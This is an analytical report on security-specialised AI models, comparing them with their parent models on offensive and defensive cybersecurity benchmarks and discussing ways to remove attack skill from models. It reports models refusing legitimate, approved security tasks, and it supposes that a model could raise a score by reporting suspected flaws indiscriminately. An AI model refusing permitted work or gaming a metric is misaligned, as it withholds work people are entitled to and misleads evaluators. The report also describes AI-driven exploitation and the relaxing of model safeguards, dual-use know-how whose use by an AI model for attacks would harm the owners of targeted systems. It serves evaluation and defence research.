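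FrontierCyber, built by Irregular, gives the model a current, off-the-shelf program or device and a goal, such as running a command on it, but doesn't point out any flaw. The model can succeed with a new vulnerability or a known one that the set-up leaves open. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a challenge in which the model had to tamper with a text message on an up-to-date phone. Astra took apart the relevant system components and found that an app with permission only to read messages could also change or delete them. It tested the attack on databases of its own before using it on the target message.

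A score of 33% on FrontierCyber is more impressive than 85% on CyberGym, and a model can improve on one benchmark without improving on the other.

### Counting a refusal as a failure

Most benchmarks give a refused task the same mark as a failed one. The score then combines willingness and skill:

score = share of tasks attempted × success rate on those tasks

If a parent model attempts 70 out of 100 tasks and solves 42, while its security version attempts all 100 and solves 60, they score 42% and 60%. But each model solves 60% of the tasks it attempts, so the 18-point gap may reflect no difference in skill.

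Excluding refused tasks from the score only partly solves the problem. Models tend to refuse the tasks that look most like attacks, and those may also be the hardest. The parent might have solved only five of the 30 tasks it refused, in which case the security version really is better.

Testing the parent again with its refusals relaxed makes the comparison more informative. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, the parent of GPT-6 Cyber. Park (2026) collected the results from OpenAI's launch charts and system card (the safety report published with a model) in *OpenAI, 승인된 보안 조직 전용 GPT-6 Cyber 출시*, a post on a Korean developers' forum. On ExploitGym, Astra scored 0.0% with its default safeguards and 42.4% with refusals relaxed, while GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%. Relaxing refusals alone therefore produced 42.4 of the 48.5 points that a comparison with the default model would credit to security training.

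Three other tests show the same pattern. In SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code, Astra scored 62.5% by default and 88.0% with refusals relaxed, while GPT-6 Cyber scored 92.8%. On a test of finding flaws in web applications, the scores were 0.0%, 32.0% and 40.3%, in the same order. On OpenAI's version of ExploitBench, they were 0.0%, 39.0% and 42.0%. On each test, relaxing refusals accounts for roughly 80–90% of the gap between Astra's default score and GPT-6 Cyber's.

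RemoteExploitBench tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in applications such as GitLab and Jenkins over a network, in a controlled environment. Astra, the parent model, scored 0.0% because it refused every task, even with refusals relaxed. GPT-6 Cyber scored 94.7%, failing a single task, which implies a set of about nineteen. This is by far the largest gap in OpenAI's figures, but it does not show whether Astra could have completed the tasks.

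Refusals can also be hard to spot. GPT-5.4 stopped partway through SuperIntel's web tests, and a simple count of the flaws it found would have shown only a weak result. A model may also offer a safer substitute, as GPT-5.5 did when it proposed a version scanner instead of an exploit.

### OpenAI's early security versions

OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber in April 2026. AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity* describes two changes from the parent model: fewer refusals for legitimate security tasks and the addition of reverse engineering for compiled programs. Outside observers can't easily tell whether the parent lacked the ability to reverse-engineer programs or had it but usually refused to use it.

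The May preview of the next version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was mainly a change in permissions, and OpenAI did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test.

The full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in June and scored higher than its parent, GPT-5.5. According to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, it scored 85.6% on CyberGym, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5 and 83.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. On ExploitGym, it scored 39.5%, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5. The Executive Brief's *OpenAI upgrades GPT-5.5-Cyber, boosts exploit success, and launches Patch the Planet* also reports a score of 69.8% on SEC-bench Pro, compared with 63.1% for GPT-5.5.

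The ExploitGym gain is the largest of the three, at more than 13 points. OpenAI may have concentrated its training on exploits, but part of the gain may also have come from fewer refusals, since writing exploits is the kind of work a general model is most likely to refuse. Refusals are less likely to have affected the CyberGym gain of about four points, because a proof of concept is a more ordinary request.

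### GPT-5.6-Cyber

GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI released in August, did worse than its parent, GPT-5.6 Sol, on some of the company's own tests.

It did better on ExploitGym. It was also better at finding new flaws and judging their severity. To test this, OpenAI gave each model the current release of an open-source project and asked for a technical write-up and proof-of-concept exploits with the greatest possible impact. The score depended on how severe the findings were and whether the write-up described that severity accurately.

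GPT-5.6-Cyber lost to its parent on a fairly similar test. Each model received a project containing a known vulnerability and an open-ended instruction to find flaws. It earned points for serious findings, old or new, for a working proof of concept and for a good report. OpenAI thinks GPT-5.6-Cyber lost because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. If so, the result reflects reporting style more than skill, and a harness that required a complete report might remove the difference. A maintainer who has to act on the report would still notice it.

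GPT-5.6 Sol also did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench under the standard limit of 300 turns, but the gap narrowed when OpenAI raised the limit to 600. GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length and use more tokens, which is a disadvantage when turns are limited. Longer reasoning may also have helped it on the tests it won, since OpenAI ran each model at its highest available reasoning level and did not hold the number of tokens equal. The results therefore don't show a defender with a fixed budget how the two models compare for the same money.

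Sol's win on ExploitBench, which consists of developing exploits, is also surprising because Sol completed only 2.0% of the requests in OpenAI's test of advanced security tasks, which included developing chains of exploits. Sol took that test with the relaxed safeguards that OpenAI gives approved defenders. Refusals evidently depend a good deal on how the task is presented, so a refusal rate from one test can't be used to correct the score on another.

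Early customers were enthusiastic. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish some work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. He did not compare it specifically with Sol.

### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber in November as "a major leap in security research". Its headline figure was a 51% relative improvement on ExploitGym, from 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber to 48.5%. Park points out that much of that improvement came from the new parent model, Astra, which had already reached 42.4% with refusals relaxed. The change of parent accounts for 10.3 of the 16.4 percentage points, and the security version adds the other 6.1.

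GPT-6 Cyber's advantage over Astra was a little larger on a harder version of ExploitGym that keeps common protections switched on, such as randomising where a program's data sits in memory. GPT-6 Cyber solved 36.9% of those tasks, about a quarter more than Astra's 29.7%, compared with a seventh more on the ordinary version. This suggests that the training helps most when an exploit takes many steps. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Cyber's clearest advantage was on long tasks. However, the system card doesn't specify Astra's refusal setting for the harder test, so Park inferred it from other scores that matched.

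FrontierCyber gave the opposite result. Irregular found that GPT-6 Cyber solved 90 of 288 challenges and Astra solved 96. A difference of six could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that the training did harm. But this is the test closest to real security work, and the extra training produced no visible gain on it. Riley reports that neither model got past fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges.

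According to Park, GPT-6 Cyber costs $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, twice the price of Astra. If both models use the same number of tokens, a team approved to use Astra with refusals relaxed could try each ExploitGym task twice for the price of one attempt by GPT-6 Cyber. Astra would match GPT-6 Cyber's result if the second attempt solved only about a tenth of the tasks that Astra failed on the first.

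### What a new general model adds

Astra improved much more on the previous general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, than GPT-6 Cyber improved on Astra. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of the same 226 FrontierCyber challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. On the challenges Irregular had predicted would be easy, the success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for Astra, and on the hard ones it rose from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" group. On CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a whole multi-stage attack, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

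OpenAI's tests support this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, so the public benchmark can no longer separate the best models. Such a score also raises the suspicion that the model saw some of the old vulnerabilities during training. OpenAI therefore built a newer version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed in the previous three months. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the scores on this version as 39.0% for Astra and 11.5% for Sol, and GPT-6 Cyber scored 42.0%. Astra, the general model, gained 27.5 points over its predecessor, Sol, and the security version added three more.

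In December, the UK's AI Security Institute reported another large jump in capability. It had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger security than its earlier test networks and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says these two general models broke into the network in every completed run, while Sol never did. The institute had switched off the models' security safeguards, so refusals did not affect the results.

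OpenAI's own risk ratings follow the same pattern. The company rated GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber "High" for security capability, and Astra and GPT-6 Cyber "Critical", the level above. The security training did not move either Cyber model into a higher category than its parent.

Some new general models bring a smaller jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found Sol only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5, which had also found the most severe flaws that Sol uncovered. When general models are improving slowly, a security version could be the better upgrade, but a defender choosing between a specialist and the next general model can't know in advance how much the general model will improve.

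### Google's Flash Cyber models

Google adapted its light Flash models for security, whereas OpenAI adapted its strongest general models and charges more for GPT-6 Cyber than for its parent. Google reports that the Flash Cyber models matched or passed larger models in a patching trial with Chrome and on CyberGym, where they scored as high as 86.2%.

On CyberGym, Google's score is 0.6 points above GPT-5.5-Cyber's and 2.4 above Claude Mythos 5's. Gaps this small mean little because the companies ran the benchmark differently. CodeMender, for instance, allowed Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber up to five calls per task. A model that succeeds half the time would succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 97% of the time. Real attempts are less independent, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. But repeated attempts suit CyberGym, since a harness can identify a good proof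 of concept by running it and checking whether the program crashes.

The score is still fair, since five calls to a light model may cost less than one call to a large one. But measuring what the security training contributed requires a comparison with the parent model. On V8, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber had 55 confirmed issues and its parent had 47. That lead is useful if it holds up in repeated runs, but counts of this size can easily differ by that much from one run to the next.

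Gemini 4 Carbon, a general model, was released in October 2026. A CyberGym score for each model would not be enough to show whether Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber still leads. A fair comparison would run both models in CodeMender on the same budget, because the case for the Flash Cyber models rests on cost. Even then, a win for Carbon would not separate the effect of specialisation from that of a newer generation. Such a win is plausible, since OpenAI's Astra, which is not a security version, beat GPT-5.6-Cyber by ten points on ExploitGym with its refusals relaxed. OpenAI's results also suggest that further security training might add a few more points to a Gemini 4 model's score.

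Google has relied on more than light specialist models. When it launched another general model, Gemini 4 Argon, in September, it gave vetted defenders access first, as Riley notes.

### The pairs side by side

The table shows each parent with its refusals relaxed where OpenAI reported such a score. For GPT-5.6-Cyber, it gives only which model did better.

| Security version | Test | Parent | Security version's result | What else could explain the difference |
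|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | CyberGym | 81.8% | 85.6% | Fewer refusals |
| | SEC-bench Pro | 63.1% | 69.8% | Fewer refusals |
| | ExploitGym | 25.95% | 39.5% | Fewer refusals, probably more than on CyberGym |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | ExploitGym | Worse | Better | Longer reasoning, fewer refusals |
| | Finding flaws and judging severity | Worse | Better | Longer reasoning |
| | Finding flaws and writing reports | Better | Worse | Shorter reports |
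| | ExploitBench, 300 turns | Better | Worse | The limit on turns |
| GPT-6 Cyber | ExploitGym | 42.4% | 48.5% | Remaining refusals, longer reasoning |
| | ExploitGym with more protections | 29.7% | 36.9% | Remaining refusals, longer reasoning |
| | ExploitBench, recent flaws | 39.0% | 42.0% | Chance |
| | SRE-Bench | 88.0% | 92.8% | Remaining refusals |
| | Web application flaws | 32.0% | 40.3% | Remaining refusals, more false alarms |
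| | SEC-bench Pro | 85.4% | 87.0% | Chance |
| | FrontierCyber | 96 of 288 | 90 of 288 | Chance |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Issues found in V8 | 47 | 55 | Chance |

The only large difference is GPT-5.5-Cyber's gain on ExploitGym, which is also one of the hardest to interpret. On tests where OpenAI did relax the parent's refusals, the security version leads by only three to eight points. The largest of these gains is on the web application test, which measures only the share of flaws a model found. A model could therefore raise its score by reporting more suspected flaws, right or wrong, and leaving a person to sort them out.

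Small changes in a test can change scores as much as security training does. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym in June. In August, OpenAI moved the benchmark to a new, more isolated set-up and reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber did better there than GPT-5.5-Cyber. The November charts give GPT-5.6-Cyber's score as 32.1%. If those charts used the August set-up, the move must have lowered GPT-5.5-Cyber's score by more than seven points, which is larger than the gap between GPT-6 Cyber and Astra. FrontierCyber has changed too. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges in Irregular's first report and 34 of 226 in a later one, so only results from the same version of the benchmark are comparable.

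GPT-6 Cyber beat its parent on all six security tests in the table for which OpenAI reported scores for both models, and scored lower only on Irregular's. This consistency is better evidence that the training helped than any single score, because six wins out of six would be unlikely if the training had no effect. However, the tests overlap, and OpenAI chose which ones to publish. Security training most likely brings a real but modest gain on the kinds of task a developer trains for, and this gain may not carry over to unfamiliar systems.

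The training also left the other abilities of GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most specialised model, largely intact. On ExpertSWE, a test of long software projects unrelated to security, it scored 82.95% and its parent, Astra, scored 83.24%, according to Park.

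## Whether skill in defence brings skill in attack

OpenAI never intended GPT-6 Cyber to be weak at attack. A strictly defensive model would be good at protecting systems but poor at breaking into them. Whether developers can build one depends on how much the two skills overlap, which varies a lot between defensive tasks.

Attackers may be able to use the products of defensive work, such as a tester's leaked report on an unrepaired flaw. Training a model to write patches or spot intruders may also make it better at breaking in. Researchers have good measurements of how useful the products are to attackers, but know much less about how defensive training affects a model's skill in attack.

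### Defensive work, task by task

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) lists an attack use for each stage of defensive work. For example, an attacker can practise against a malware detector. The list doesn't show how much an attacker gains from each use, so the last column below gives a rough judgement.

| Defensive task | What an attacker also needs | Overlap |
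|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | The same search, in someone else's software | Nearly complete |
| Judging severity | Working out what an intruder could gain from a flaw | Large |
| Writing patches | Understanding the cause of a flaw, but not repairing it safely | Partial |
| Analysing malware | Taking a program apart without its source code | Partial |
| Detecting intrusions | Knowing which actions leave traces | Small |
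| Responding to intrusions | Changing settings on many machines quickly | Small |

Judging the severity of a flaw often means planning an attack. Tidegate's maintainers can most reliably learn whether the missing length check could give an intruder control by working through the exploit, at least in outline.

Writing a patch starts with finding the cause of the flaw, which an attacker also wants to know. But according to Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), patching is harder than finding flaws because the model has to remove the flaw without changing what the program is supposed to do, and often has to infer that purpose from the code. Attackers rarely care whether the program still works properly afterwards. Guo and colleagues also list patch writing as a skill that helps with writing malware and exploits, but most of that help comes from general programming ability, which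 any coding model has.

Malware analysts work out what a hostile program does and how to recognise it. This requires reverse engineering, which attackers can also use to study commercial software whose source code is secret. Writing a rule that recognises the malware is much less useful to an attacker.

Responders cut infected machines off from the network, reset passwords, restore backups and reconstruct what happened. Guo and colleagues point out that an agent able to install patches automatically could install malware the same way. The danger comes mostly from the agent's administrator rights, which an attacker doesn't get by getting a copy of the model.

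### Why a proof is closer to an attack than a log search is

To confirm a flaw, whoever found it has to get outside data to the flawed code, shape that data so the code mishandles it, and observe the result. An attacker has to do the same and then turn the mishandling into something useful to them.

How much work it takes to get from demonstrating a flaw to exploiting it depends on the flaw. Turning a message that crashes Tidegate into control of the server takes much more work. But suppose Tidegate also has a website where a utility can read another utility's records by changing a number in the web address. Demonstrating this flaw convincingly requires reading a record that belongs to someone else, which is the attack itself.

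Searching logs for an intruder is a different kind of work. Logs record events such as logins and programs starting, nearly all of them innocent, and the analyst looks for events that are unusual for the organisation. This takes some knowledge of attacks, but a person can recognise a stolen password in use without knowing how to steal one. A finding, such as one account logging in from two countries within an hour, is of little use to anyone outside the organisation. Outsiders usually can't do this work at all, because the logs are inside the network.

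Defensive knowledge and tools can still help attackers in some ways. An intruder who knows what analysts look for can hide better, and criminals with their own copy of a detector can adjust their malware until the detector no longer flags it.

### How much of an attack a proof of concept contains

Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, measured the distance between a defensive answer and harm. Their benchmark, published in November, contains 430 tasks built from known vulnerabilities and from security competitions. Each task has three phases, and the model normally starts each phase afresh:

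- In the analysis phase, the model gets the source code and must find and explain a flaw.
- In the proof-of-concept phase, it also gets a description of the flaw and must demonstrate it.
- In the exploit phase, it gets the same material and must achieve an attacker's goal, such as running its own code on the target.

One task uses an old flaw in PHP, a language for building websites. A good analysis explains that a function for reading compressed files mishandles an error and can write outside its own memory. A proof of concept makes PHP crash, while an exploit gives the attacker remote control of the server.

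The team treated every analysis request as safe and every exploit request as risky. Requests for proofs of concept could be either, so three security experts gave each one a Task Weaponization Score, based on how much more work it would take to cause real harm with a minimal correct answer.

| Score | What the proof of concept provides | Example | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evidence that the flaw is reachable | An overlong folder path that crashes the text editor Notepad++ | 99 |
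| 2 | A limited effect that the attacker controls | Corrupted memory in Chrome that a specialist might build on | 58 |
| 3 | A powerful capability that still needs adapting | Making a server send requests to private services on its network | 80 |
| 4 | The attack itself, or nearly | Running commands of the attacker's choice | 193 |

In 273 of the 430 tasks (63%), the proof of concept scored 3 or 4, so a defender who asked for it would be asking for most of an attack. The share among all vulnerabilities is probably lower, because nearly half of the tasks come from a collection of vulnerable web applications and services, where a demonstration and an attack are often the same thing, and another 135 come from a public archive of exploits. The scores also depend on judgement. Pairs of experts gave the same score only 52.5% of the time, though they agreed 82.4% of the time on whether a task belonged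 in the lower or upper half of the scale.

Saebo and colleagues tested the scores by asking two open models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro, to write exploits with and without a working proof of concept. Across both models, a proof of concept that scored 3 raised the number of successful exploits from 25 to 35 out of 48 attempts, and one that scored 4 raised it from 36 to 52 out of 54. Both models also needed far fewer tokens. The researchers saw no comparable increase for proofs that scored 1 or 2, which fits the idea that a crash alone is of little use to an attacker.

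The models wrote more than half of these exploits without help. Withholding a proof of concept therefore slows an attacker who has a capable open model, but often doesn't stop them.

In a smaller trial with 50 tasks, the team let GPT-5.6 Terra carry its work from one phase into the next. The exploit phase then took 5.3 turns on average instead of 15.2, although the model refused about as often as before. Measured in turns, about two thirds of the work of exploitation was already done once the model had analysed and demonstrated the flaw. The model also succeeded slightly more often on risky requests, but the team ran the trial only once, so that gain could be due to chance.

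### Results by phase

The main test covered ten models, seven of them closed. Five of the closed models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused every proof of concept and every exploit. They differed only on analysis, where Astra refused five of the 430 requests and Opus 5.5 refused about half. The other two closed models complied with some of the riskier requests, but their refusals hardly reflected the level of risk. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the lower-risk proofs of concept and 13% of the higher-risk ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused more of the lower-risk proofs (93%) than of the higher-risk ones (76%).

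The three open models provide better evidence of skill because each refused at most ten of the 1,290 requests. Saebo and colleagues could automatically check the answers for 401 phases, 239 of which they defined as safe and 162 as risky. The open models succeeded on 62–68% of the safe phases and 59–64% of the risky ones.

A difference that small could easily be chance, so these results show no sign of a model that helps defenders much more than attackers. The comparison is rough because the researchers told the models what the flaw was in the exploit phase, while in the analysis phase the models had to find it in files the researchers picked out. The two sets of checked tasks also come from different mixtures of software. The similar scores show that these models could both explain and exploit flaws, but not that the two are equally hard.

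### Attack skill that nobody aimed for

None of the three open models is a security specialist, and other general models have also become good at attack without special training. Anthropic described Claude's early ability to find and exploit flaws in security competitions as a by-product of building a generally useful assistant. Claude Mythos Preview, also a general model, is much more capable at this. Saebo and colleagues recount Anthropic's report that engineers with no security background used the model to get working exploits overnight.

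If attack skill can arise from general training, a developer can't prevent it just by leaving attacks out of the security training. Anthropic took a similar approach with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in autumn 2025. A small team trained the model to find and patch vulnerabilities in code and to test simulated networks for weaknesses, but deliberately left out training that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation and writing malware.

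The model's scores on attack-related tests rose anyway. Cybench is a set of competition challenges, many of which require the model to break into something. Given ten attempts at each challenge, Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5%, compared with 35.9% for Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released in February of the same year. Sonnet 4.5 also solved more challenges with one attempt at each than Claude Opus 4.1, a larger model released only two months earlier, solved with ten.

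On CyberGym, Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9% of the known vulnerabilities with a budget of $2 each, and 66.7% when Anthropic allowed 30 attempts, which cost about $45 per vulnerability. With 30 attempts, it also found new vulnerabilities in more than a third of the projects. Another copy of Claude compared Sonnet 4.5's patches with people's patches and judged only 15% to be equivalent. Anthropic notes that this undercounts good patches, because a flaw often has more than one correct fix.

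These results show that leaving exploitation out of the security training did not keep Sonnet 4.5's attack-related scores down, but they don't show that the defensive training raised them. Sonnet 4.5 was also a newer general model, and Anthropic published no scores for a version without the extra training. Cybench includes defensive work too, such as a challenge in which the model had to extract malware from recorded network traffic and decrypt it. Part of the training was dual-use, since penetration testers also test networks for weaknesses.

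Sven Krasser, chief scientist at CrowdStrike, a security firm that partners with Anthropic, praised Claude for inventing creative attack scenarios. CrowdStrike uses these scenarios to study how attackers work.

### Strong at attack, weak at reading logs

Evidence from intrusion detection suggests the opposite. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026), Simbian, a company that sells AI software for security operations, tested whether general models could find an intruder in the logs of a Windows network. The test replays recordings of 106 real attack procedures, with names and times changed so that a model can't rely on memory. In each run, the model queries a database of 75,000 to 135,000 log records. It has to report the exact time of every malicious event without being told how many there are.

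To pass, a model had to find at least half of the evidence for every tactic (an intruder's broad aim, such as stealing passwords or collecting files). None of the five models in the paper passed. Claude Opus 4.6 reached that level on five of 13 tactics, and the other four models reached it on none.

Three different figures for Opus 4.6 circulated after the launch:

- Chona and colleagues give 3.8%, the average share of malicious events that the model correctly flagged. They tested five models on 26 simulated attack campaigns.
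- Kumar, who is also Simbian's chief executive, gave MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?* a best score of 4.49%. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* describes this as the share of flags found in a larger set of results, with 11 models and more than 880 runs.
- Simbian's press release gives 46%, which is the average amount of attack evidence detected per tactic. Black Hat MEA calls the same figure a coverage score.

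The first two figures measure the same thing on different sets of runs, and in both the best model missed more than 95% of the malicious events. The 46% must measure something coarser. Jacobs (2026), in *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks*, reports that the model's scores by tactic ranged from 63% for its strongest down to 25% for collecting files, and no average of scores in that range could be 4%. The coverage score probably gives credit for noticing part of an attack. For example, a model that flags four of the 200 log entries left by a password theft has found only 2% of the entries but has still detected the theft.

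A security team might care more about the 46%, because one good lead can be enough to start an investigation. It is still a poor result for a model working alone, which would miss more than half of the evidence even by this more generous measure. Cheaper models did worse. GPT-5 found 2.24% of the flags and cost $1.07 per run, compared with $17.98 for Opus 4.6. It often ended its run as complete before using all 50 queries.

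These models are capable in other parts of security, and Niels Provos's harness relied partly on Opus 4.6. Kumar's explanation is that attackers have a clear target, while defenders have only partial traces. An attacker can also see whether an exploit worked, but a defender searching logs gets no signal that the search is complete. Models may have been trained more on tasks that a program can mark right or wrong.

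The test doesn't prove that the two skills are separate. Simbian did not measure the same models' attack skill under the same conditions, and Kumar drew the contrast with Mythos, which was not among the five models in the paper. The models also worked in a simple loop, without the background knowledge of the organisation that an analyst would have. Simbian sells a harness that supplies this knowledge and says it reaches 95% accuracy for customers, but nobody can compare that figure with the benchmark without knowing what it counts. In June 2025, Simbian had tested models inside its own product on the narrower job of investigating alerts, where an alert had already pointed the model to something suspicious. It found the models more capable than people commonly believed.

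The models in the benchmark are also several generations old. The safest conclusion is that being good at finding and exploiting flaws did not make those models good at hunting intruders without help. That makes it more plausible that a developer could train the hunting skill separately, but such training might also change attack skill.

### Does AI help attackers more?

Guo and colleagues argue that AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Balassone, who works with the security firm Alias Robotics, and colleagues tested this claim by having AI agents compete against each other, and found no significant advantage for attack. The two studies mostly address different questions, so their conclusions conflict less than they seem to.

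Guo and colleagues reviewed research papers and reports of real incidents, graded how far AI had spread into each step of attack and defence, and then reasoned about who stood to gain. They point out that an attacker can fail many times and needs to succeed only once, while a defender does harm by missing one attack or blocking legitimate users. Attackers can therefore use unreliable AI sooner. Defenders also take time to install patches, and the paper cites an average of 471 days in hospitals. Because AI searches are partly random, attackers and defenders searching the same program may find different flaws, so the defenders' patches may not fix the ones the attackers have found. In the long run, Guo and colleagues expect the balance to shift towards defence as AI helps people write and verify safer software.

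Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each on a commercial training platform. In each match, two teams defended identical vulnerable machines while attacking each other's. Each team had one agent for attack and one for defence, all running on Claude Sonnet 4, so there were 46 attempts at each role.

| Outcome | Teams, of 46 | Share |
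|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the other team's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and nobody got in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders did significantly better when patching a single flaw counted as success. Their lead disappeared when they also had to keep the services running, because the agents often broke something else, such as the remote login settings, while making repairs. On the strictest definition of success, attackers were 13 points ahead, but with so few matches this isn't statistically significant.

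The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that attackers and defenders performed equally well. The 95% confidence interval for the strictest comparison runs from a defensive lead of about 4 points to an attacking lead of about 30, which is easily consistent with a real advantage for attackers. The rules also favoured defenders in some ways. Defenders started with full administrator access to their own machine, while attackers got only a network address and 15 minutes to work. A patch also took effect as soon as the agent had written it, so the 471-day wait central to Guo and colleagues' argument can't occur in such a match.

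Balassone and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that their results hold in every setting. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same people, says the matches "empirically refute" the argument that AI favours attack, but 23 short matches can't refute it. Alias Robotics develops the framework that the agents ran on, and Balassone and colleagues end their summary by urging defenders to adopt such frameworks.

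Later evidence from actual use is more encouraging for defenders. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) found that firms with early access to Mythos Preview disclosed many more flaws, with no sign that attackers exploited the additional ones.

A model equally skilled at attack and defence could still help defenders more, if they get it first or know their own systems better. Which side benefits more therefore doesn't settle whether a model can have only one side's skills. The matches are relevant to that question mainly because the same general model played both roles, with only its instructions and access changed.

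### Where a defence-only model is plausible

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), a position paper, proposes training strong attack agents, keeping them inside a closed test environment, and using what they discover to build separate defensive agents. The defensive agents would handle detection, root-cause analysis and repair, and developers could release them safely.

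Detection and most of the response to an intrusion are the most plausible items on that list, because analysts mainly have to recognise attacks and they work on data that outsiders don't have. Installing patches and keeping an inventory of machines belong in the same group. Root-cause analysis fits less well, because an attacker could use a model's explanation of exactly why Tidegate mishandles a message to target the flaw. Writing patches falls in between. A developer could train a model only to repair flaws that someone else has already located, but the model would still learn something about what flaws look like.

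Skill in finding flaws, confirming them and judging their severity doesn't seem separable from skill in attack. Google, OpenAI and AISLE also advertise these tasks most, so the defensive models that are easiest to make safe would not replace the ones defenders now most want.

Even a model trained only to read logs would keep its base model's attack skill unless the developer removed it. Through their choice of training tasks, developers can control only whether they add to that skill.

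None of these studies measured how much training a model in defence improves its skill at attack. To do so, researchers would switch off a base model's refusals and test its skill at attack. They would then train one copy on defensive tasks only and test it again with the same harness and budget. They would give a second copy the same amount of training in ordinary programming for comparison, because any practice with code might raise attack scores a little. Training separate copies on log searches, incident response and patching would show which tasks carry over. Anthropic came close to this experiment with Sonnet 4.5 but lacked the comparison model.

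The researchers would have to confirm that the defensive training worked, which is hard. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) reports on three small open models trained to detect vulnerabilities in code. One of them, Qwen3-4B, improved by 27 to 42 percentage points, mainly because it reached a verdict on more than 91% of the samples, up from only 37% before training. It improved about as much on kinds of weakness missing from its training data as on those included, so it had probably learned to give an answer but not much about vulnerabilities. The other two models mostly stayed the same or got worse.

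If a model like that showed no increase in attack skill, the result would mean little, because the model had gained hardly any defensive skill that could carry over. The experiment therefore needs defensive tests that a model can't pass just by answering more often. Simbian's log search is one candidate, since the model has to name exact events. Another is *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark in which an agent investigates a network after a break-in and writes a report. Another model grades the report against a list of findings.

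## Removing attack skill from a model

Anthropic left exploitation out of Claude Sonnet 4.5's security training, and the model's scores on attack-related tests rose anyway. A developer who wants a defensive model with little attack skill therefore has to limit the skill that general training produces. The developer can filter attack material out of the training data, make a finished model unlearn it, or distil only the wanted skills into a smaller model.

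Refusals and request filters leave a model's attack skill in place, which is why GPT-6 Astra could write exploits as soon as OpenAI relaxed its refusals. If the skill is successfully removed, rephrasing a request or changing a setting doesn't bring it back. But approved defenders also lose access to it, including penetration testers who need exploits for their work.

### What each method changes

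Filtering removes attack material from the training data before the model learns from it. Usually, a list of terms first picks out suspect documents, which takes little compute, and a classifier then judges each one. Both steps make mistakes. Cisco had trouble just separating security text from everything else, and separating out attack material is harder because a typical public report on a flaw explains the cause, demonstrates the problem and describes the repair. Dropping the report to keep the model from learning the exploit also keeps it from learning the repair. Correcting a bad filter also means repeating the training.

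Unlearning starts from a finished model. Li, Pan and colleagues introduced a widely used method, RMU, in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It needs one collection of text to forget and another to retain. As a model reads, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers, which later layers use. RMU adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = (distance between the new model's numbers on the "forget" text and a fixed random target) + α × (distance between the new and the original model's numbers on the "retain" text)

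The first term scrambles the model's internal representations of the unwanted subject. The second preserves its representations of everything else, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Unlearning tends to damage the model's knowledge of closely related subjects, where the model uses the same weights for both.

In selective distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's answers to chosen prompts, such as requests to repair a flaw that someone has already located. The student doesn't directly learn skills that are absent from those answers. However, it usually starts from a pretrained model that already has other skills, as Foundation-Sec-8B did, and a student that starts from scratch needs far more training.

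*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. The researchers made a model unlearn something, added noise to a copy of its weights, and trained the copy on the first model's outputs. In one experiment they removed multiplication and division from a small model and kept addition and subtraction. This worked about as well as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the computation. So closely related skills can be separated, at least in a toy case where a program can label every example correctly, but nobody can label security text that cleanly.

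No known method permanently removes a skill from a model if other people can retrain its weights. Retraining tends to bring back unlearned material quickly, and material filtered out of the training data more slowly.

### Experiments on dangerous facts

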